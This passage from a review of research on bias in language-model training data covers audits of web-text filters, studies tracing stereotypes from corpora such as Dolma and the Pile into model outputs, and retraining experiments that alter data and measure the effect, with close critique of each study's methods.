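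*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. The study extracted each owner's interests, occupation and location, then ran six quality filters and four English-identification filters on another page from the same site. A GPT-3-style classifier largely sorted pages by topic. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, while 38% of news correspondents' pages were in the top-scoring tenth, the highest share of any occupation.

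The language identifiers had a clearer geographical slant. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages had a translation next to the English, and in others the names of local people, places and products seem to have caused the software to misidentify the language. Pages from Asia still scored lowest on all four identifiers after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length.

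Lucy and colleagues found mixed evidence that filters favour higher-status sources. Pages from less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on quality. But nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, which they had not expected, and a country's wealth was not significantly related to its pages' scores. They did not try to infer race or gender, because few people state these on their websites.

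### African American English in twelve collections

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open collections to find out how much African American English they contain, whether it is authentic and how filters treat it. Using the same dialect classifier as Dodge and colleagues, the study found the dialect in 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, a general-purpose collection, or about one document in 15,000. The highest share, roughly 0.18%, was in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. FineWeb-Edu had by far the lowest share, at 0.0009% (15,907 of 1.8 billion documents). In a sample of FineWeb, the larger collection from which its developers selected FineWeb-Edu, the share was 0.03%, so selecting for educational value appears to have cut it to about a thirtieth.

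C4 exists both with and without its word-list filter. The last row shows what the filter removed, calculated from the counts for the two versions in the rows above.

| | All documents | Labelled African American English |
|---|---|---|
| C4 without the word list | 395 million | 447,032 |
| C4 with the word list | 365 million | 280,604 |
| Removed | about 8% | about 37% |

The list removed the labelled documents at almost five times the overall rate. Their removal rate is close to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported, but both figures use the same classifier, so neither independently confirms the other.

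That classifier was trained on tweets and is unreliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of the dialect, all with training in linguistics, to judge 1,054 texts from C4. The annotators found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the machine-labelled texts, depending on the classifier's confidence, and the share was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The published check also covers only documents to which the classifier gave at least a 50% probability of being African American English, about 60,000 of the 280,604. For the rest, African American English was apparently just the most likely of the four options.

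The 37% is therefore the loss rate for pages that the classifier labelled, and the rate for the dialect itself could be quite different. If 40% of the labelled pages were genuine, the list could in principle have removed anywhere from none to more than 90% of the genuine pages. Other evidence makes a rate near zero unlikely. Deas and colleagues used a second program that looked for grammatical constructions instead of typical vocabulary, such as "he at home" for "he is at home". All 17 constructions were less frequent in the version of C4 filtered with the word list.

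In the filtered C4, the annotators rated 28.9% of the texts that did contain the dialect as inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. Both rates were higher without the word list, so the list did some of what its users wanted. But the annotators hardly agreed on these two questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping. Individual speakers objected to many of the texts, but these results don't establish that speakers in general would object to the same ones.

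They agreed much better (0.62) on whether a native speaker had written a text, and thought this unlikely for 51% of the texts. Most of those did not look human-written. Others came from companies' social media accounts, including one that urged customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the labelled documents in the filtered C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are a real part of Black culture but poorly represent how people talk to a chatbot. Collecting more text of this kind would raise the dialect's share of the data, but might also teach a model more of the caricature.

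Finally, Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to remove pages labelled African American English than pages labelled White-aligned. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text. The result is weaker than it looks, partly because the researchers chose pages to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 80%, and in C4 annotators confirmed the fewest labels in that range. Some filters may also have been rejecting lists of search terms, whose loss would not matter. The White-aligned pages were also about 50% longer on average, and some filters favour longer pages.

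A second test avoided the labelling problem by using known sources of the dialect. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or song lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) supports this view. It examined each component of the language modelling pipeline and found that disparities between dialects entered at every stage. Individual fixes reduced particular gaps but did not close the overall one.

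### Audits of newer filters

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that educational classifiers, which were supposed to improve on word lists and on resemblance to Wikipedia, still give higher scores to text in an encyclopedic style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers they tested, between 5% and 7% of the pages crossed the usual threshold of 3 only after rewriting. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

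A language model's rewrite may also make a muddled page clearer, which would justify a somewhat higher score, and the experiment did not compare groups of writers. Still, someone who explains a subject well in a conversational style, or in a dialect that encyclopedias do not use, would presumably be at a disadvantage. This is consistent with the very low share of African American English in FineWeb-Edu.

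In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four toxicity filters, including the C4 word list, on English web sentences that mention a person's gender or origin. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. A different list, of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

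These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they do not measure how much of all the text about a group the word list removes. For example, if the filters flagged 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another, and the word list accounted for 8 of the 10 and 50 of the 100, its rates would be 80% and 50%, but it would remove 8 sentences about the first group and 50 about the second. The study does show that the word list accounts for an unusually large share of the flagged sentences about transgender people and women.

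Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. One of the sentences flagged by a toxicity classifier described how doctors examine a wart. The true rate of needless removal may be lower, since Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The study also covered three guardrails, models that screen the inputs and outputs of finished products. In the same preselected text, all three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. Filters could thus remove text about a group before training, and guardrails could then block answers about that group in the finished product.

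### Text in other languages

Most of these audits cover only English, and for many other languages the main difficulty is having very little text to filter. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) sorted the 30.9 billion documents of FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, by language and region in *FineWeb-CLaR*. They found 1.33 billion documents in British English, 3 million in Bosnian from Bosnia and 546 in Chichewa from Malawi, where millions of people speak it. The counts are rough because the researchers inferred regions from web addresses, which worked for only a quarter of the documents, so more Chichewa may be among the rest.

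A language can have a fair number of documents that come mostly from one website. In about a third of the combinations of language and region studied closely, a single website supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 cases, one website supplied all of them, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations. A model trained on machine translations would learn their errors as part of the language.

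The same project shows how sampling can mislead an audit. An earlier version used a sample with only about a fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean seemed to be missing from the data across every cultural topic. The gap disappeared in the full collection, because much of the text about the Caribbean is in English and the sample had left most of it out.

Filters designed for English can cause further losses. *Fanar*, a 2025 report on an Arabic-centred AI system, shows a high-quality Arabic article that failed one of the C4 filters. The system's developers built an educational classifier for Arabic that was about 70% accurate, roughly as good as the English original. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages in FineWeb-2 and found that identical processing left them with quite different mixtures of commercial, educational and other content. A filtering threshold that suits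 German may therefore be too strict or too lenient for Finnish.

Sometimes an audit finds a gap but cannot explain it. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a collection of 1,077,804 Somali documents. The language identifier found none in Maay Maay, a mainly spoken variety. People may have published almost nothing in it, earlier filters may have removed what there was, or the identifier may have mistaken it for standard Somali. The remedies would be, respectively, to collect new text, change the filters or improve the identifier. The developers plan to look for Maay Maay text separately for the next version.

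## Tracing studies: comparing training text with a model's output

Unlike an audit, a tracing study measures the same association in both the training text and the model's outputs. If the theory is right that models match word frequencies, the occupations that appear most often with "she" in the training text should also appear most often with "she" in the outputs.

Suppose nine in ten of the surgeons a model describes are men. If the proportion is the same in its training text, the model may simply have reproduced it. If only six in ten surgeons in the text are men, something else must have added to the imbalance. Researchers can't tell these cases apart without the training text. Few developers publish theirs, so researchers mostly use open models such as Olmo and Pythia.

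### Gender and occupations in Olmo

In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared the first 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens it was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved up to 100,000 documents and counted gendered words such as "he", "uncle" and "she" in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women were also under-represented compared with US employment statistics, so inequality in the labour market does not fully explain the imbalance in the text.

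The researchers then had the model continue openings that gave no hint of gender, such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They used 23 prompts, four settings for choosing words and three versions of the model, and collected 50 responses each time:

220 × 23 × 4 × 50 × 3 = 3,036,000 responses.

They measured stereotyping by the distance from an even split between men and women. With two genders, an occupation's score is

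|women's share − 0.5|,

which runs from 0 for an even split to 0.5 if only one gender appears. Homemaker was the occupation most strongly linked with women in Dolma, at 84.8%, so its score is 0.848 − 0.5 = 0.348. The average for all occupations was 0.25, equivalent to a typical split of 75 to 25.

The "base model" in the table is the model after pretraining alone. The model was then trained on example answers (supervised tuning), and after that on pairs of accepted and rejected answers (preference tuning).

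| | Dolma text | Base model | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stereotype score | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Average change in women's share, compared with the text | – | −8.5 points | +10.5 points | +27.1 points |
| Score for construction jobs | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Score for healthcare support jobs | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The training text and the final model have the same average score, but the text favoured men, whereas the model over-represented women in most occupations after preference tuning. Healthcare support was almost evenly split in the text and heavily female in the model's output. Women's share rose by about 51 percentage points in engineering but only 10 in construction and 7 in repair work, so the stereotype of a "man's job" partly remained.

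Scores for whole sectors can also hide stereotypes. The cleaning sector scores only 0.02 in Dolma, although one of its four occupations is homemaker. An average of the four separate scores would be at least 0.087, so links with men in the other jobs must have cancelled out much of homemaker's link with women.

The tuning data explains only some of the changes. The example answers were more balanced than Dolma, with 61% male and 39% female associations. In repair work they leaned slightly towards women (52%), yet the tuned model gave women a smaller share of these jobs than Dolma did. Preference tuning rewards a model for moving away from the rejected answers, which were more male-skewed than the accepted ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this pushed the model towards women, which could explain how it went past an even split although the accepted answers also leaned towards men. They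 did not test this explanation by retraining.

The tuned models also received different prompts, because the base model could not follow instructions. The base model continued unfinished sentences, while the tuned models answered requests, such as to describe a person who would suit a job. Some of the apparent effect of tuning may therefore come from the change of prompt.

### What "amplified" means

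Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplified the bias in its training text. Their measure of amplification is the average, over all occupations, of

women's share in the outputs − women's share in the text.

A negative result means that women's share is lower in the output than in the training text. This usually, but not always, exaggerates the existing imbalance, because most occupations in the text already leaned towards men. If women's share of plumbers falls from 10% to 5%, and their share of homemakers falls from 85% to 80%, both changes count as −5 points, but the first makes the output more stereotyped and the second makes it less so. The rise in the average stereotype score from 0.25 to 0.35 is clearer evidence that the outputs were more lopsided than the text.

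Even this comparison depends on how the researchers counted. In Dolma they counted gendered words sentence by sentence. In the outputs they classified whole responses and discarded any that contained both male and female words. Suppose nine of ten passages about plumbers describe a man and one describes a woman, and three of the nine also refer to a customer as "her". If each person is referred to by one gendered word, 4 of the 13 gendered words are female, or 31%. Discarding the three mixed passages leaves seven, of which one describes a woman, or 14%. The same text would look much more male under the second method, so some of the measured amplification could come from the difference in counting.

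The settings that control how the model chooses words could also contribute. One of the four settings used a temperature of 0.7, which would reduce a 25% share for women to about 17% if the model's probabilities matched the text. The study reports that the settings and types of prompt had little practical effect, because they explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. But women's share differs so much between occupations that even a sizeable shift could explain little of the variation. If the standard deviation across occupations were 20 points, an eight-point drop in one of the four settings would explain only about 3%.

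Thaler and colleagues also found that women's share in the text correlated strongly with their share in the base model's outputs, and less strongly after tuning. A correlation shows whether the two shares rise and fall together, but it doesn't measure their levels. If a model halved women's share in every occupation, the correlation would still be a perfect 1.

### Diseases and race in the Pile

For some associations, researchers can also compare both the text and the model with real-world data. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) did this for diseases. The researchers searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, and counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile, with ten sentence templates, including one stating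 that patients with a disease "are usually" members of a given group in America. The higher the probability a model assigned to the sentence for a group, the higher that group ranked for the disease. For 15 of the diseases, the researchers also had official US figures on how common the disease was in each group.

They compared the rankings with a measure called Kendall's tau:

(pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

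Five groups make ten pairs. If two rankings order seven pairs the same way and three differently, tau is (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

The tau between the models' rankings and the official figures was near zero at every model size. The rankings usually matched the Pile better, especially for gender, but not closely. Indigenous people came second from bottom in the text for 86 of the 89 diseases, while the models put Hispanic people in that position for nearly all of them. Larger models generally followed the text's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones did, and the match was no better for frequently mentioned diseases than for rarely mentioned ones. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues describe the text and the rankings as aligned, but their detailed results on race don't support this.

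A poor match does not prove that the text had little influence, because the counts are crude. For example, "white" may refer to a patient or to white blood cells. The researchers tried software that would have separated such meanings, but it was too slow for a collection of this size.

The comparison with reality has a different problem, because the official figures give the rate of a disease within each group, whereas the template is about which group most patients belong to. Suppose a disease affects 5% of a group of 200 million people and 10% of a group of 4 million. The smaller group has twice the rate, but it has only 400,000 patients, while the larger group has 10 million. A model that named the larger group would be right about most patients but would still be counted as out of line with reality. Group size may explain why white people came first in the text for 87 of the 89 diseases,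 although Indigenous people often had the highest rates. It does not explain why the models ranked Hispanic people below Indigenous people, who are a far smaller group.

Chen and colleagues also tested models whose training text they could not search, including the Llama 2 family. The Llama 2 models tended to rank Black people first when the template was in English or Spanish, and white people first when it was in Chinese or French. All the templates concerned patients in America, so disease rates cannot explain the difference, which must come from how the models learned each language or from the wording of the translations. None of the post-training methods they examined brought the rankings closer to the official figures.

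### When the training text is secret

OpenAI does not disclose what text it used to train ChatGPT, so *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) used online media as a stand-in. The study examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and found that women consistently appeared younger than men. The gap remained when ages were calculated from birth dates instead of judged from faces. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men when photographed. US census data showed no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce as a whole.

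The researchers used older language models as summaries of what people write online. GPT-2 Large represents words as long lists of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. They measured whether the lists for 3,495 social roles, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", were closer to those for sentences about men or women, and to those for sentences about young or old people. Roles closer to the sentences about men also tended to be closer to the sentences about old people, with a correlation of 0.87.

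They then had GPT-4o mini, a version of ChatGPT, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names of similar popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The invented women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When the researchers asked the model to score the résumés from 1 to 100, scores rose with age, and more so for men. Each extra year raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. The difference is small, but it could decide who gets an interview if an employer takes only the top few. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

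These results fit the idea that ChatGPT learned the age gap from the web, but Guilbeault and colleagues could not compare the résumés with the model's training text, which is secret. The attitudes that shaped online media may also have influenced the people who wrote or rated answers during post-training. The census figures do not give ages by gender for individual occupations, so a 1.6-year difference could be accurate in some of the 54 jobs. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) has a similar limitation because it compares disease associations in widely used datasets with outputs from GPT-4, whose training text is also secret.

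### From word counts to particular documents

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, looked for documents that might have taught Olmo to associate foods and clothes with particular cultures. They used a stricter test than whether two words appear in the same document, since such words may have little to do with each other. They had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality probably likes to eat or is probably wearing, and collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures.

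Li and colleagues then searched Dolma for documents that mentioned both the culture and the item. They counted a document as evidence of a link if it mentioned the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, and if the culture and the item appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text the model could process at once. If the other cultures came up more often, but no more than twice as often, the culture and the item had to be within two sentences of each other. They classed an item as memorised for a culture if such documents made up an unusually large share of all the documents mentioning the item, compared with the shares for the other cultures for which the model had produced it.

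By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items. Many of the rest were generic, such as a T-shirt, or belonged to another culture, as when the model dressed a Korean neighbour in a kimono. Cultures that appeared often in Dolma had more memorised items, and some rare ones had none. This links under-representation in the text to a representational harm, since the model gave people from rarely mentioned cultures generic or borrowed descriptions. The researchers inferred memorisation from document counts. They did not remove the documents to test whether the model would stop producing the item.

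Tracing a single biased answer to its source is harder, and a stereotype may have no single source. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 sentences about nurses use "she". Deleting one of the 80,000 would lower the share only from 80% to 79.9998%, even though together those sentences determine the association between nurses and "she".

Influence functions estimate how a training document affects a model's output without retraining the model. Roughly, a document gets a high score if learning from it would change the parameters in a way that makes the output more likely. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three versions of the method by retraining small models on controlled selections of text. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammatical feature or fact in question. An investigator tracing a sexist answer this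 way might therefore get a list of high-scoring documents with nothing recognisably sexist in them.

Search methods also often miss the source of an answer, even when one exists. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine models on invented encyclopedia articles, so the researchers knew which article supported each answer. They also wrote decoys on the same topics that lacked the crucial facts. On average, the best existing search method ranked the right article in its top ten results only 37.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for their own method. Neither of these studies tested social bias, which should be harder to trace because thousands of documents may each contribute a little. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool for tracing outputs back to trillions of training tokens. The tool can help find text that resembles a biased answer, but the resemblance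 does not establish that the text caused the answer.

### When text and output match for another reason

Even a close match between a model and its own training text can have more than one explanation. Sentences about welders may contain "he" unusually often and also mention heavy lifting. If the model has learned from other text that people who do heavy lifting are usually men, it may write about male welders whatever pronouns appear near the word "welder". The pronoun counts would match the model's outputs, but changing those pronouns would not remove the bias. Researchers can adjust for some alternative explanations, but not for every other feature of the text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adjusted for word frequency and sentence length, and found that models' stereotyped preferences correlated with word associations in their training text.

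The type of model also matters, which fits Hooker's argument that bias does not come only from data. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares two types of model trained on the same data. One fills in a blank using the words on both sides, and the other predicts the next word. The blank-filling models used gender-neutral pronouns for people in given occupations much more often, but both types still strongly favoured male pronouns. However, the tests differed slightly, since the blank-filling models filled a gap and the next-word models chose the most likely of several complete sentences.

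Counting pairs of words can also miss text that matters. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Rewriting History* using facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They took a stretch of Olmo 2's training data, replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact the model had just learned, and retrained the model on the altered stretch. Its accuracy on those facts fell but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from earlier training. But when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half, the model no longer learned the facts. This change was much less targeted, affecting 17% to 44% of the documents, but the result suggests that the model had also been learning from documents that a count of word pairs would miss.

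## Training experiments: changing the data and measuring the result

Researchers can test whether some text caused a bias by changing the text, retraining the model and measuring the bias again. If nothing else has changed, any difference beyond chance must come from the text, and the theory predicts such a difference. Training a large model several times is expensive, so most of these experiments repeat only part of the training, use small models, or compare models that others trained for another purpose.

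### Swapping pronouns

The Pythia models suit this kind of experiment because their developers saved 154 checkpoints, or copies of each model at different points in training, and published the order of the training text. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) went back to the checkpoint where 7% of the training remained and trained from there on the same documents in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They did this for four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated it for one of them with the last 21% of training.

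They measured the result with CrowS-Pairs and with WinoBias, a test built from sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Their version of WinoBias measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the pronoun that matched the stereotype for an occupation. Stereotyped preferences fell on both tests at every model size, and general language ability barely declined. On WinoBias, the largest model switched from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring its opposite, so a small share of the training text was enough to undo a preference learned from the rest.

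However, the swap removed most references to men instead of balancing the text. If half the occupations in a test are stereotypically female, a model that answers "she" every time will score 50%, the same as a model with no preference. This could explain some of the improvement, but not a score below 50%. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

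Nadkarni and colleagues, who also rewrote training data in their experiment on facts, tried a more targeted swap. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned an occupation on which the model had shown bias, from "he" to "she" for mostly male occupations and from "she" to "he" for mostly female ones. They made the change near the start of pretraining instead of the end, in the Olmo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences narrowed in both models for both sets of occupations.

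Nadkarni and colleagues had chosen sentences on which the model was biased at the time, so some of the gap might have disappeared by chance. They therefore also retrained the models on the original text and used the results as the baseline. They ran each version three times because even identical runs gave different results, apparently due to small variations in how the work was divided among processors.

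### Political text with the hate speech removed

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether ordinary political writing can make a model treat groups unequally. They built six collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, three from news sites and three from Reddit, and used a classifier to remove hateful text. They then further pretrained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection.

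The models' answers to a political questionnaire usually moved in the expected direction, though most shifts were small. RoBERTa shifted the most, after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Its score on social issues went from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

Feng and colleagues next trained four of these versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy was almost the same, between 88.3% and 88.8% on one of the two datasets. The scores differed more when they separated the hate speech by its target:

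| Text used for extra pretraining | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 90.19 | 86.22 | 85.63 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 89.96 | 85.13 | 86.20 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 88.91 | 86.35 | 86.93 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 88.43 | 86.86 | 83.69 |

The models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against white people. The differences were less than two points. The results for men don't fit the pattern: the two right-leaning collections produced the best score and the worst. The collections also differed in topic and style, so politics may not fully explain the differences. A website that used one of these models would protect some groups slightly less well than others because of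 training text that contained little or no overt hate.

### How early bias appears

Yahia and colleagues carried out the largest study of bias during training, covering more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. In Olmo 2 1B, scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining, and then levelled off. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before training to 57.7% by step 20,000, about 1% of the way through.

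The model's general language ability improved over the same period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are among the common word patterns that a model has to learn to write fluently. To check this, they measured how strongly words were associated in the training text:

association of *u* and *v* = log₂ [P(*u* and *v* near each other) ÷ (P(*u*) × P(*v*))].

If "lazy" appears within 40 words of "Italy" four times as often as expected by chance, and "diligent" twice as often as expected, their associations with "Italy" are 2 and 1, so the text favours "lazy" by 1. The researchers calculated this difference for each test item and compared it with the model's preference. The two were uncorrelated before training, but from step 2,000 onwards the model tended to prefer the stereotype on items where the text favoured it.

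This supports the theory's account of word frequencies, although the researchers did not alter the text in this part of the study. The simultaneous rise in bias and language ability is weaker evidence, because almost anything a model learns early will follow a similar curve, even if it has little to do with stereotypes.

The scores at step 0 also show a problem with the test. An untrained model has no stereotypes, yet it chose the stereotyped sentence for only 20.7% of the CrowS-Pairs items on religion. It gives every token about the same probability, so the result probably depends on how the software divides each sentence into tokens. By step 20,000 the religion score had doubled to 41.4%. The model had moved towards the stereotype, even though a score below 50% would normally count as a preference against it. Changes in a score are therefore easier to interpret than its distance from 50%.

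### Data recipes and random seeds

Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that other researchers had trained on different mixtures of text. Each model had the same design and about 1 billion parameters, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of items on which some of these models preferred the stereotype. DCLM-Baseline and Falcon are collections of filtered web pages.

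| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma only | 56.17 | 60.97 |
| 75% Dolma, 25% DCLM-Baseline | 57.66 | 61.82 |
| 50% of each | 58.56 | 61.40 |
| 25% Dolma, 75% DCLM-Baseline | 58.62 | 63.49 |
| DCLM-Baseline only | 59.15 | 61.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by quality classifier | 57.30 | 62.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by educational classifier | 52.00 | 59.97 |
| Falcon and Common Crawl | 56.05 | 61.68 |
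| Falcon and Common Crawl, top 10% by quality classifier | 59.75 | 63.68 |

Keeping only the top 10% of documents by the same quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for the other, but raised the StereoSet score for both. One of the mixtures had a higher StereoSet score than either of its components alone. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effect of a filter or a mixture depends on the text it is applied to and the type of bias.

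Some of these differences may be due to chance, however. Each recipe's score came from a single training run, and a model's result also depends on its random seed, the number that determines its starting parameters and the order of its training text. Yahia and colleagues measured this effect with ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. The CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points. If the models in the table vary as much, the difference between two runs on the same text would have a standard deviation of

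1.21 × √2 = 1.7 points.

A drop of 1.85 points could therefore be due to chance. The rise of 3.70 points is harder to attribute to chance, but a few gaps of that size would not be surprising among 25 recipes. Chance could also explain the odd result for the mixture. On CrowS-Pairs, the score rises steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline, as expected if the model averaged its sources.

The educational classifier had the clearest effect in the table, lowering the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.15 points. This alone does not show that the model is fairer, because a filter that reduces stereotypes in a model may also remove much of what some groups write. The same classifier was used to make FineWeb-Edu, the collection in which Deas and colleagues found by far the least African American English. The classifier also does not guarantee a low score, since a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57.19%.

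Removing Reddit posts from Dolma barely changed the overall scores. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Developers could easily reach different conclusions about the change depending on which test they used.

For individual types of bias, seeds seemed to matter much more. The score for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, a spread of 19 points, among models that had trained on the same text. But this part of CrowS-Pairs has only 72 items, so the spread amounts to 14 items. Suppose each model had picked the stereotype at random, with a probability of 57% on every item. The standard deviation would be

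√(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 72) = 5.8 points,

almost exactly the 5.9 points that the researchers observed. The spread may therefore reflect how few items there are more than any real difference between the models. In either case, one score from one model is a poor guide to whether a change in the data worked.

### Does post-training change the bias?

The Olmo 2 models' scores changed little during post-training. Yahia and colleagues used activation patching to look for changes inside three small models: Olmo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

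They first ran a model on two sentences, one describing Italy as full of lazy people and the other as full of diligent people. They recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token, and its preference for one sentence over the other. Next, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Italy", which disrupted the preference. They then repeated the noisy run but put back one of the original activations, and calculated

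recovery = (restored preference − noisy preference) ÷ (original preference − noisy preference).

If noise reduces the preference from 0.5 to 0.1 and restoring the activation brings it back to 0.4, the recovery is 0.3 of the 0.4 lost, or 75%. A high recovery means the activation carries much of the information behind the preference.

The important step was to swap activations between the versions of a model before and after post-training. Activations from the earlier version restored about as much of the preference in the later version as the later version's own activations did, and the same was true in the other direction. This suggests that post-training had not changed how the model represents Italians, because otherwise the swapped activations should not have worked. The strength of the preferences changed only modestly. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in Olmo 2 and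 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to deal with bias during pretraining instead of relying on post-training. The patching results suggest that the stereotypes remain after post-training, but post-training had barely altered the models' parameters. Their typical similarity to the earlier versions' parameters was between 0.987 and 0.9999, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Models this similar might have interchangeable activations for many behaviours, including some that post-training had changed. Testing one of those changed behaviours for comparison would make the result more convincing.

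The conclusion also seems to conflict with the tracing study by Thaler and colleagues, in which post-training moved the first Olmo model from under-representing women in most occupations to over-representing them. But the two studies measured different things. Thaler and colleagues asked the model to describe a worker and counted how often the worker was a woman, while Yahia and colleagues gave the model two finished sentences and compared their probabilities.

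Both results could be true. Suppose a model describes 10% of engineers and 90% of nurses as women, and post-training raises these figures to 60% and 98%. The share of women rises sharply among engineers but is still higher among nurses, so a test that only records which occupation the model links more strongly with "she" would give the same result before and after post-training.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the preference would shrink in the example, and Yahia and colleagues found only modest changes in size. Post-training may affect how a model answers a request much more than it affects the probabilities the model gives to sentences someone else has written. The two studies also used different models and tuning data, and Thaler and colleagues changed their prompts after tuning.

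Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, but the early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer. Olmo 2 1B and 7B also strongly favored particular answer letters, even after post-training. Because the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that always picks "A" gets a bias score near zero. The main results therefore come from likelihood tests on models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the patching results come from models about a tenth of that size. These results don't show how a large modern assistant would answer a user or whom it would recommend for a job.

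### Exchanging the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the influence of pretraining and later training more directly. They took two pretrained models, Olmo 7B and T5 11B, and the two sets of example instructions and answers their developers had used to tune them. They tuned each model on each set, three times with different seeds, and tested the tuned models for 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

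Models that shared the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that the instructions were not the main source of the biases. Shared pretraining also mattered more in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned on two shared datasets.

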